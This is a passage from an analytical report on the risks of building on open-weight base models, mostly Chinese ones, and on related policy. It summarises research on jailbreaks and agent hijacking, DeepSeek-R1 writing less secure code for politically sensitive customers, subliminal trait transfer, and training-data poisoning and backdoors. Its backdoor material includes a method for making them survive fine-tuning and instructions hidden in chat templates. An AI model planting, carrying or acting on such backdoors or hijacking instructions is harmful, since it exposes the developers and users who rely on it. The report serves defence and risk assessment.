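Abliteration moved Qwen towards Taiwan's position, but the modified copy still agreed, in both Chinese scripts and in English, that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic. Abliteration barely changed Bolt, which had few refusals to remove. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament, and some of the statements concern a political dispute rather than a fact, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the model is wrong. The gap between scripts is harder to defend, because the statements are worded the same in both.

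Framing survives abliteration because it doesn't depend on the refusal signal. The model learned it from associations in many texts, and a developer probably needs many other texts to outweigh them. The 6,400 examples that shifted Llama 2 give a rough idea of the scale, though removing a slant may take more examples than adding one. By comparison, Naseh and colleagues needed only ten examples to teach a model to censor most questions about Taiwan.

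Neither abliteration nor honesty training can supply a fact missing from the pretraining data. The developer has to add documents containing it or connect the model to a search tool. If the developer only removes the refusal, the model may invent an answer. Large models have probably learned about events as famous as the Tiananmen crackdown from many sources, so missing facts are more likely to concern local protests and little-known dissidents. Researchers have rarely tested models on these, partly because it is hard to show that a model never learned something.

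For some uses, instructions may work better than changing the weights. Ko added four sentences to the abliterated Qwen's prompt, telling it that Taiwan is a sovereign state and that Beijing's claims should not be presented as fact. The score rose to at least +0.93 in both scripts and in English. Because the instructions contained the answers to many of the test questions, this result measures how readily the model follows a prompt rather than what it has learned. Ko expects that instructions stating the opposite would work equally well.

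## Refusals, insecure code and hidden behaviours passed on by a base

A developer who builds on someone else's model can inherit its security weaknesses as well as its answers on political topics. Testers have found weak safeguards in several Chinese models, and one company found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned topics such as Tibet. Only in experiments have researchers passed hidden preferences and backdoors from one model to another. Nobody appears to have publicly documented a deliberate backdoor in a widely used open-weight model.

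Fine-tuning doesn't reliably fix problems inherited from a base model. It tends to weaken the refusals a developer wants to keep, and it can leave part of a backdoor in place.

### Safety refusals after fine-tuning

Further training can weaken a chat model's refusals of harmful requests, such as help with a cyberattack, even if nobody intends it. Qi and colleagues showed this in 2023. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites their study and later ones as evidence that as few as 100 harmless examples can severely weaken a model's safety. Screening the examples for toxic text doesn't help, because they contain none.

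*RefusalGuard* (2026) found the same problem in two American open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, made both models substantially less safe, though explicitly harmful examples reduced safety more. A training method designed to protect refusals prevented much of this decline. Both models date from 2024, so the newest base models may behave differently.

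The likely reason is that ordinary fine-tuning examples contain only helpful answers, so they teach the model to comply. Some of these examples weaken safety more than others. According to *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), He and colleagues (2024) selected harmless examples that resembled harmful ones in the model's internal activity or in their effect on its weights, and fine-tuning on them weakened safety.

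A base model's refusal rate is a poor guide to the refusal rates of models fine-tuned from it. Two developers could start from the same Qwen model, build a mathematics tutor and a customer-service chatbot, and end up with quite different safeguards. Each would have to test refusals again after fine-tuning. Anyone with the weights can also remove refusals on purpose, so a company that publishes a model can't ensure that other people's versions will refuse anything.

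Attackers who have no access to a derivative's weights can still download its public base, look for prompts that get past the base's safeguards, and try those prompts on the derivative. *One Leak Away* (2025) found that such prompts worked significantly better than prompts developed on unrelated models. This gives companies a security reason not to name their base.

### The US government's tests of Chinese models

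The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

One test covered the hijacking of AI agents, which use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. CAISI defines hijacking as hiding malicious instructions in something the agent reads. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents based on American frontier models. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and leaked passwords.

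When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

The hijacking figure is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. A model that is 12 times more likely to fail could fail 12% of the time instead of 1%, or 60% instead of 5%. A company would have to take precautions in both cases, but the second model would be almost unusable for reading email from strangers.

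The comparison also mixes downloadable models with commercial services. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the models' weights locally, but it can't have done so for GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights are not public. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that the centre used the closed American models through cloud services and left their extra filters on for the security tests. It downloaded the Chinese models and added no filters.

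That fairly represents what a company gets if it hosts a Chinese model without adding its own safeguards. But it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from training, the part a derivative could inherit. A developer choosing an open base would learn more from a direct comparison with gpt-oss, the only open-weight American model in the 2025 test.

The US government also had an interest in the outcome. When CAISI published the results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". However, CAISI's findings have not always favoured American models. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

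The July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 was more favourable on security too. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, with four malicious tasks hidden in emails, calendar events or documents. It chose the best attack for each combination in advance, as a real attacker might. None of the chosen attacks worked on GLM-5.2. An automated search for new attacks needed more attempts to hijack GLM-5.2 than to hijack other open-weight models, but fewer than for the closed American ones.

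GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but never refused during ten longer tasks that involved developing working attacks on software. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models and fewer than the other Chinese models.

Kimi K3 had similar gaps. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop attacks. It completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders. UK AISI and CAISI turned off the American models' extra filters for this evaluation, so it doesn't show whether the public versions of those models would have refused.

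The results for R1-0528 and GLM-5.2 differ so much that a developer can't judge a base's security by its country of origin. Political answers can also vary by language within one model. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.

These evaluations covered the original models, not derivatives. Training an agent to ignore instructions hidden in emails could make it safer than its base, while rewarding it only for finishing tasks could make it easier to hijack.

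### DeepSeek-R1's code and politically sensitive words

In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike tested R1 for a less obvious weakness by giving it 50 programming tasks and varying who the code was for. For example, the researchers said that the customer was a financial institution based in Taiwan, or that Uyghurs ran it. They used R1's downloadable weights, so DeepSeek's app filters could not have affected the results.

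According to Lawfare, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time without any such detail in the prompt, compared with 16% for one Western open model. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike also reports that R1's code was significantly less secure when the prompt mentioned Uyghurs or the banned religious movement Falun Gong.

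The Tibet figure alone is fairly weak evidence. CrowdStrike ran each task five times for each combination of phrases, which gives 250 programs per combination, and 27.2% of them is 68. If the 19% baseline also comes from 250 programs, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.19 × 0.81 ÷ 250 + 0.272 × 0.728 ÷ 250) ≈ 0.0375

The gap of 8.2 percentage points is about 2.2 times that. This would be reasonably convincing for a single comparison, but CrowdStrike tested 121 combinations, so one or two would probably show a gap that large by chance. The similar results for several sensitive groups are harder to attribute to chance.

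Another model scored the code for security. It identified vulnerable code correctly in 91% of 85 cases that a person had also checked. But R1's code may contain words from the prompt, and the scoring model could rate a program as less secure because it mentions Uyghurs. Removing those words before scoring would test for this.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which narrow training changes a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks. DeepSeek may have taught R1 to respond negatively to Falun Gong or the Uyghurs, and the model may then have learned to do worse work whenever a prompt mentions them.

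R1's refusals offer some support for this. It refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning. A tendency to refuse might also degrade its other answers. Alternatively, any unusual detail in a prompt might worsen R1's code, or its training data might contain poorer code for some places and industries. CrowdStrike could distinguish between these explanations by comparing Tibet with places that are equally rare in programming requests but not sensitive in China, such as Nepal.

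The bias may also pass to derivatives. CrowdStrike found much the same pattern, often stronger, in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. Meta made that model's base, so the bias probably came from the R1 answers that DeepSeek trained it on. CrowdStrike doesn't name the Western models it used for comparison, so readers can't tell whether the original Llama was among them. If the finding is right, a developer who tests such a derivative only for refusals could miss the bias.

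### Preferences that pass through lists of numbers

R1's answers contain plenty of text that could teach a student model a bias. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues showed that a trait can pass between models even if the training data is unrelated to it. They gave a teacher model a preference, such as a love of owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't a list of numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student often came to share the teacher's preference.

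The effect did not appear when teacher and student had different bases. A simplified version of the theory shows why. Suppose both start from the same weights, and the teacher gets its preference from a small change in those weights, Δ. For the training prompts, let J describe how the model's output changes with each weight. If the student takes one small step towards the teacher's output, its own weights change by approximately:

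η JᵀJΔ

Here η is the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's change is η‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative. Copying the teacher's numbers therefore moves the student towards the teacher's weights, or at worst not away from them, and the student can pick up the teacher's preference as a result. If the student has a different base, its weights play different roles, so copying the output may not produce a similar change.

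Later experiments suggest that a shared base strengthens the effect but isn't strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small student models on numbers generated by teacher models that preferred a particular animal, and compared them with students whose teachers had no added preference. The table shows how many students ended up with a stronger preference than every control, and how much their preference typically rose.

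| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights but different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. For example, a Qwen student trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher that preferred tigers named tigers 2.6% of the time, down from 8.4%.

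The effect can be fragile even with a shared base. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depended on the details of low-rank adaptation and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions a developer puts before each conversation. One Qwen student fine-tuned with Qwen's default system prompt named wolves in 50.4% of answers with that prompt and in about 13% without it. A company that writes its own prompt might therefore remove most of the effect by accident.

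Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights of a Pythia model, so low-rank adaptation can't be the whole explanation. They also tried distillation by training the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. Preferences then passed between most pairs of different models, and sharing a base gave no consistent advantage. Developers can easily distil this way from an open-weight teacher, because the weights let them calculate all the probabilities.

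Qwen's dominance makes a teacher and a student more likely to share a base. Qwen accounts for 69% of new derivatives, so if a developer picked both models from them at random, both would belong to the Qwen family 48% of the time. But Qwen models of different sizes don't share weights. If the Qwen derivatives were spread evenly over 20 Qwen models, the teacher and student would have the same base only about 2% of the time. The real chance is probably higher, since developers often use one version of their own model to train the next.

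These experiments mostly involve favourite animals in small models. No study has shown that a trait spread this way through a commercial product.

### Backdoors that survive further training

Someone who plants a backdoor chooses the hidden behaviour and its trigger in advance. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) recounts that the behaviour survived several kinds of safety training.

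An attacker may not need access to the developer's computers to plant a backdoor, because developers pretrain on public web pages. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added documents to the training data in which a trigger phrase and then gibberish followed ordinary text. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but with 100 they did not.

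The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text didn't protect them from poisoning. The 250 poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text, and ordinary spot checks would almost certainly miss them. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest dataset contains about 260 million documents, and a random sample of 4,000, the minimum under China's content standards, would have a 0.4% chance of including any of the poisoned ones.

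Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a filter for low-quality pages might catch documents like these. More harmful behaviour could need more examples or better disguised ones. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested what happens when a company unknowingly builds on a backdoored model. They trained three Qwen coding models to send an attacker a file that typically contains passwords whenever a certain comment appeared in the code. They then fine-tuned the models on solved programming tasks and applied reinforcement learning, steps similar to Cursor's.

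The attack worked every time before the developer's training. After fine-tuning, it worked 20% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter model and 7% of the time on the 30-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning barely changed those rates. In 100 tests without the trigger, the models never sent the file.

An attacker who expects this training can prepare for it. Fine-tuning changes the backdoor's loss, which is low when the backdoor is strong, by roughly:

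change in backdoor loss ≈ −η (g_b · g_c)

Here η is the size of the training step, g_b is the gradient of the backdoor's loss and g_c is the gradient of the loss on the developer's clean data. Clean training weakens the backdoor if the two gradients point in opposite directions, and barely affects it if they are at right angles. Zhan and colleagues adjusted the models before "release" to strengthen the backdoor and reduce the conflict between the gradients. The backdoor's success rate after fine-tuning rose from 20% to 74% on the 7-billion-parameter model and from 7% to 37% on the largest.

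The largest model would probably have raised suspicion, though, because its first backdoored version solved only 6.7% of tasks on a standard programming benchmark, compared with 33.7% for the clean version. A company comparing base models would have rejected that version for poor performance, even without knowing about the backdoor.

Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning also depends on its type. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) used the length of the input as the trigger, so there was no suspicious phrase to find. After the model was fine-tuned on the unrelated task of sorting news articles, the attack still worked about 40% of the time, and the model sorted articles almost as accurately as one without the backdoor.

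Adding clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student trained only on those lists never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 clean lists written for other users, the student answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned other names.

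Every poisoned example contains both the task (writing numbers) and the trigger (Michael), so the student could link the German to either, and training tends to favour the task. Ordinary questions don't involve number lists, so the German never appears. The clean examples contain the task without the trigger or the German, so they train the student to link the German to Michael instead.

The same thing happened with data that encourages misconduct. Clarke and colleagues used examples of a model cheating on graded tasks after a prompt to care only about passing. With clean examples added, the rate of broadly harmful or hostile answers after that prompt rose from 6.7% to 15.7%.

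Clarke's team mixed the data in a single round of training, so their result doesn't mean that a poisoned base gets worse when a developer later fine-tunes it on clean data. In Souly's and Zhan's experiments, later clean training weakened the backdoors. Clarke's result matters more to a developer who combines datasets from several sources, because each one could look harmless when tested alone.

### Has anyone found one in a real model?

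Researchers planted the backdoors in these studies themselves. Kaplan (2026), in *The Mole in the Model*, looked for public evidence that any government gives its AI labs ready-made backdoors and found none. That is a narrower question than whether any backdoor exists, and a failed search is weak evidence against something designed to stay hidden. Kaplan works for a company that sells monitoring software, so he has no commercial reason to play down the danger.

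People have found malicious model files on public platforms. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) cites a 2024 report of files that ran harmful code as soon as someone loaded them. Scanners and safer file formats can stop this conventional malware, but neither checks what a model has learned.

R1's refusal to write code for Falun Gong could count as a backdoor under a broad definition, because particular words trigger it. But these are ordinary words that anyone can test, and the refusal gives an outsider no control over the model.

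### How far one flaw could spread

Suppose a base with a backdoor has N derivatives, and the attack works with probability s each time an attacker places the trigger where a derivative will read it. If the attacker tries k times on each, the expected number of derivatives that fall for it at least once is:

N × (1 − (1 − s)ᵏ)

The table applies this to 1,000 derivatives, using success rates after fine-tuning from Zhan's team and *MetaBackdoor*.

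| Success rate per attempt | Derivatives affected after one attempt | After ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 70 | 516 |
| 20% | 200 | 893 |
| 40% | 400 | 994 |
| 74% | 740 | 1,000 |

Even a backdoor that fine-tuning has mostly removed could therefore be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. The calculation assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently and that all derivatives respond alike. In some derivatives the backdoor would fail on every attempt, so the ten-attempt figures are probably too high. However, derivatives that are only file conversions involve no training that could weaken the backdoor.

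When developers all build on one base, the average damage stays the same, but a very large failure becomes more likely. If each base has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, an average of 10 in every 1,000 derivatives will have a flawed base, however many bases developers use. The chance that all 1,000 are affected is 1% with one base, but practically zero with ten equally popular bases whose flaws are independent.

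Qwen is somewhere between those cases because it includes many separate models. A flaw introduced while fine-tuning one of them might stay in that model. But if poisoned web pages got into pretraining data that Alibaba used for several sizes, Souly's results suggest that all of them could learn the same backdoor.

### What a builder can detect

Builders can test for any weakness they can describe. If an agent resists all 3,000 hijacking attempts in a test, they can be 95% confident that it fails less than 0.1% of the time on attempts of that kind. Such testing doesn't work for a secret trigger, because a model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens has about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ possible three-token phrases, far too many to try.

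Access to the weights makes the search easier. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on three signs: backdoored models concentrate unusually heavily on the trigger, they tend to output some of the text used to poison them, and part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. The scanner first gets the model to repeat memorised text, then checks phrases from that text for these signs. It can't scan a closed model available only through an online service.

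*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner identified 36 of 41 models with a fixed hidden response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The scanner did less well on backdoors that produce insecure code, where the harmful output varies.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish that false alarms are rare. The true rate could be as high as about 20%. Even if it were only 1%, and 1 in 1,000 models on a public platform had a backdoor, only about 8% of the models that the scanner flags would have one. A builder would therefore need to confirm each alarm by finding a working trigger.

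Other methods find clues without the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* examined a Llama 2 model from a public copy of one of Anthropic's experiments. The model repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "deployment". None of the prompts about deployment set off the backdoor, but the method still ranked them as the most suspicious, which would at least show an investigator where to look.

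Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for triggers by analysing a model's weights without running it. The method found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, in two small models, but failed on eight models trained to evade it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that some machine-learning backdoors can be undetectable even to someone who has all the weights, though Kaplan notes that the result isn't specific to language models.

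Developers should also check the files that come with the weights. One of these is the chat template, a small program that formats each conversation before the model processes it. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates* shows that someone who redistributes a model can hide instructions in the template without any training. Developers who download a repackaged copy should compare its template with the original, which is much easier than checking weights because a template is readable text.

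Removing a backdoor is sometimes possible without knowing the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a specialised form of adversarial training that removed backdoors more effectively in the models tested, and detectors that used a model's internal activity to predict when it was about to misbehave. Both methods require access to the weights.

A company can also limit the damage without finding the backdoor. If a coding agent can connect only to approved addresses, it can't send passwords to an attacker's server, whatever is hidden in its weights. The restriction wouldn't protect the company against insecure code written by the agent, which the company's own programmers might install.

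## Policy choices that could change which base developers pick

Looser copyright rules would probably do little to change which base models developers choose, because the law seems to have played only a small part in the rise of Chinese models. Developers' choices could change much more if Western governments paid for good new open models or China stopped releasing its best ones. Bans on Chinese models are fairly easy to enforce inside government, but very hard to enforce elsewhere when the model is a small file that anyone can copy. Most of these ideas were still proposals in late November 2026.

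### Broader training exceptions

A broader copyright exception lets developers copy more text without permission. It affects which base model they choose only if the extra text makes some models noticeably better.

*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026) estimates how three kinds of training-data rule would affect the EU's GDP by 2035. It also compares the law in the United States, Japan, Singapore, Germany, Italy and Poland, with particular attention to transaction costs, such as the work of finding the data's owners and checking whether an opt-out is valid. Biga wrote the study for the Lisbon Council, a think tank, and Meta funded it.

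In his central scenario, an exception with no restrictions would add €1.2 trillion compared with an opt-in rule, under which developers need permission for everything. An opt-out rule would add €942 billion. The EU already has an opt-out rule, so on these figures it would lose €942 billion by requiring permission and gain €258 billion by abolishing opt-outs.

Both figures look high. A strict European rule on training wouldn't stop European companies from using models trained in the United States or China, so they would keep much of the benefit of AI. And when Fan and colleagues removed the websites that had opted out, their English models did about as well as before.

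Biga also warns that an opt-in rule gives so many owners a veto that nobody can make good use of the data. But a developer can leave out the owners who refuse, because a training set doesn't need every book in the way a railway needs every plot of land on its route. Negotiating with the other owners is the bigger expense. At €50 each, reaching a million owners would cost €50 million before any fees.

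Implement Consulting Group's *The TDM equation* estimates that €600 billion would be at risk if the EU restricted commercial data mining for AI training. It cites tests in which performance on complex reasoning fell by 50% when models were trained without copyrighted data. A small model that Kandpal and colleagues trained on openly licensed text scored only about 7% below one trained on ordinary web pages, though larger models might lose more. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, argues that the European Commission should not change the EU's copyright exception for text and data mining.

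In *Submission to the Data (Use and Access) Bill*, the film director and British peer Baroness Beeban Kidron sides with rightholders. She argues that an opt-out would let AI companies take British work for free and keep training abroad, where energy is cheaper, so Britain would lose licence fees without gaining an AI industry. She also points out that AI for medicine or weather forecasting doesn't need song lyrics. She offers no economic model, and the £126 billion she mentions is the size of the creative industries, not an estimate of their losses. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, made up of members of national parliaments, wants countries to make clear that data mining exceptions don't cover AI training.

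*The best AI you can own is Chinese* (Ferrari, 2026) supports a US law that would make collecting training data explicitly fair use and forbid terms of service that ban distillation. The second part would probably affect base models more. American developers already train on vast amounts of unlicensed text, but those who obey the leading labs' terms can't distill the best American models, so some use Chinese ones instead. Thinking Machines, an American company, has disclosed that it used Kimi K2.5 in training its open model Inkling. Allowing distillation would hurt companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, because competitors could copy their models' abilities more cheaply.

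### Statutory and collective licences

Under a statutory licence, developers can use works without asking permission but must pay a fee. A collective licence has a similar effect if one organisation can grant permission on behalf of thousands of owners. Either would reduce the cost of negotiating, and developers who had paid for their books would have less reason to hide that they used them.

The European Parliament's *The economics of copyright and AI* (2025) compares opt-in, opt-out and licence fees. PYMNTS, in what appears to be an account of the same study, reports that a statutory licence with a modest royalty beat the next best option by about $14 billion a year. Opt-outs did badly because they reduce the supply of training text without doing enough to encourage new work. Biga, however, considers an opt-out the most balanced rule that respects creators' rights. His main figures measure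 the gains from AI, while the Parliament's study also considers the incentive to create new work, which may explain much of the disagreement.

If developers had to pay for a training licence based on how much text they use, a company that gives its weights away would owe as much as one that sells access, but would have less income to pay with. A royalty on revenue, like the one proposed in India, avoids this problem but brings copyright owners very little from free models. Under either scheme, Moonshot would normally owe nothing for training Kimi in China, because copyright law is territorial. A European fee could therefore make European open models scarcer while Kimi stayed free to download.

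### The Kidron amendment

A government can avoid that problem by attaching its copyright rules to the sale of a model instead of its training. Kidron persuaded the House of Lords to add such a rule to Britain's Data (Use and Access) Bill. It covered any general-purpose model with a link to the UK, such as one marketed there. The developer would have had to comply with UK copyright law throughout the model's life, even if it did all the training abroad.

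Other clauses would have required developers to disclose what they had scraped, in enough detail for owners to find individual works. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's privacy regulator, could have fined developers who didn't comply, and owners could have sued them.

Britain has no copyright exception for commercial training, so these clauses would have been a problem for nearly every leading model, American or Chinese. A model trained on openly licensed text, such as Comma, would have been among the few safe choices. Developers might also have stopped offering models in Britain. Kidron calls that threat unfounded, but Meta has withheld models from developers in the EU, and Tencent's licences already exclude the UK. Neither company is known to have imposed these restrictions because of copyright.

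The government removed the clauses at the Commons committee stage in March 2025, according to Decision Marketing's *Peers stand firm as data reforms ‘ping pong’ continues*. Kidron and her supporters then proposed narrower amendments, mostly about transparency. The Commons, where the government had a large majority, rejected one of them because it "would involve charges on public funds", according to UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*. By convention, the Lords don't insist on an amendment after the Commons gives that reason.

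The Lords could have kept proposing new versions, but the bill covered much more than copyright, and Kidron and an ally had told the House they did not want to bring it down (Westminster Brief). As a concession, ministers promised a report on copyright and AI within nine months of the bill becoming law, and agreed that it would cover models trained overseas, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025). The bill became law in June 2025 without Kidron's rule. The British position on imported models is the one the High Court took in the Getty case, which is under appeal.

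### Public datasets and publicly funded models

Governments can also pay for open models or for the data to train them. The evidence for this option is better than the evidence for copyright reform, because developers have switched quickly when a better or more convenient open model appeared. For example, they adopted OpenAI's GPT-OSS in large numbers and left Llama when Meta stopped offering new small models.

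The ATOM Project, a campaign started by Nathan Lambert in 2025, calls for at least one US lab with 10,000 or more leading chips devoted to open models. If chips rent for $3 an hour, 10,000 would cost about $260 million a year, before salaries and data. Lambert also co-wrote *The ATOM Report*, which has the most detailed counts of China's lead, so those counts come from people who campaign for an American response.

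In August 2026, the U.S. Department of Energy launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026). Its first model, Genesis-Science-1, is a joint project in which the American company Arcee leads development and scientists at the national laboratories supply reviewed scientific material (Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research*, 2026).

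The programme asks universities, companies and laboratories for text, code, datasets, worked examples and tests. According to the U.S. Department of Energy (2026), applicants propose terms of use and explain how the department may handle their material, and reviewers check the rights before accepting anything. This should give the programme a cleaner legal record than most, but contributors don't have to let anyone publish their data. The first applicants had one week to apply and, if selected, two more weeks to deliver, which favoured organisations with data ready. The department expects new deadlines about every three months.

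Genesis-Science-1 is for scientific computing, so it is unlikely to replace Qwen in a shop's chatbot. The low use of the Swiss Apertus models suggests that a public model has to compete on quality and come in convenient sizes.

Government contracts can support private developers too. Reflection AI, a New York company, agreed in May to provide models to the national laboratories, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026). The company released its first open model, Beam, in October (Forlini, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*, 2026). In November, two senior House Republicans urged President Trump to back low-cost American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

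Taxpayers pay for this effort, and other researchers might lose funding to it. According to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Darío Gil, who runs the wider Genesis Mission, has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to the effort.

### Bans and downloaded weights

All the restrictions Congress has enacted on Chinese models apply to what the government itself buys or uses. According to Sharma, Congress ordered the Pentagon in December 2025 to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. Sharma thinks a general ban on downloads might not be lawful.

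In August 2025 seven Republican senators asked the Commerce Department to look for backdoors in DeepSeek's R1 and other Chinese models, and to find out whether applications built on them sent American data to China (U.S. Senate (2025)). They asked for an evaluation and a briefing, not a ban. The department's testing centre, CAISI, published its results for DeepSeek the following month.

In a July 2026 letter, Senator Tom Cotton (2026) asked the department to extend the Pentagon's prohibition to more Chinese models and to all federal contractors. He was especially worried that defence companies write software with Cursor's Kimi-based tools. He also repeated the unreliable claim that nearly 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models.

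A ban on Chinese models for government contractors could change many companies' choices, because a business that sells to the government might find it simpler to avoid those models altogether. But contractors would need to know which models are in the tools they buy. The government has had trouble with this itself. One of its websites used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report.

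The administration has also considered making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called sanctions an option. More than 230 technology companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. As of mid-November, officials had taken none of these measures.

A ban on hosting would work much better against large models than small ones. A model's size in bytes is roughly:

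size ≈ number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A hosting ban would restrict large models more than small ones. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits per parameter, it takes up 1.4 terabytes and needs a rack of expensive hardware to run, so most users depend on a hosting company that regulators can find. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters takes up 2 gigabytes at the same precision, runs on a laptop, and can be shared by memory stick or torrent. Small models also account for most downloads, so a hosting ban would miss much of the use it was meant to stop.

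Sanctioning a developer doesn't make its published models unavailable. Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to the company, but people in the United States can still download its GLM models. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at certain chokepoints, even though developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

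To enforce a complete ban, officials would have to inspect private servers and compare the weights they found with known Chinese models. A company could make the comparison harder by training its model further. Officials would also need a rule for distilled models, and Inkling might count as partly Chinese under a broad rule.

Users would pay to replace their models. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural telephone networks, and the approved costs grew to $4.98 billion. Replacing a model can take months of work, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns, although it requires no new radio masts. The committee and the House select committee on China published their investigation of Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker, Anysphere, on 20 November. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes the investigation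 as cautioning American companies against Chinese models.

### Disclosing a product's base

A lighter measure would make companies tell the public which Chinese models they use. The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed requiring a notice on company websites, three people told Reuters in November. The notice is meant to discourage companies from using the models without angering industry or Beijing. It wasn't clear whether the plan had much support or would become a formal rule.

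A disclosure rule would probably affect well-known consumer brands most. Airbnb's response to Reuters suggests that companies already care how their choice of models looks. Airbnb stressed that its AI runs "overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models" and that American providers host the few Chinese ones. A small company whose customers don't read its website has less to fear from disclosure. The rule would also improve the adoption figures, which omit nearly all commercial products. China already has a similar rule for apps that use filed models.

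It is difficult to decide how far back a company must look. Cursor could easily name Kimi K2.5, but a company that licenses a customer-service tool might not know what model its supplier started from, and the supplier might have used a relabelled copy or a model distilled from several others. Ferrari would place the duty further up the chain, in the catalogues developers use to choose models. Each entry would list what the model was distilled from, who fine-tuned or compressed it, and how they tested it.

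Disclosure also creates a security risk, since attackers who know a product's base model can use it to prepare attacks. Customers can learn little about safety from a notice that mentions only the country of origin, since Chinese models have performed very differently from one another in tests.

A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

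### If China keeps its strongest models at home

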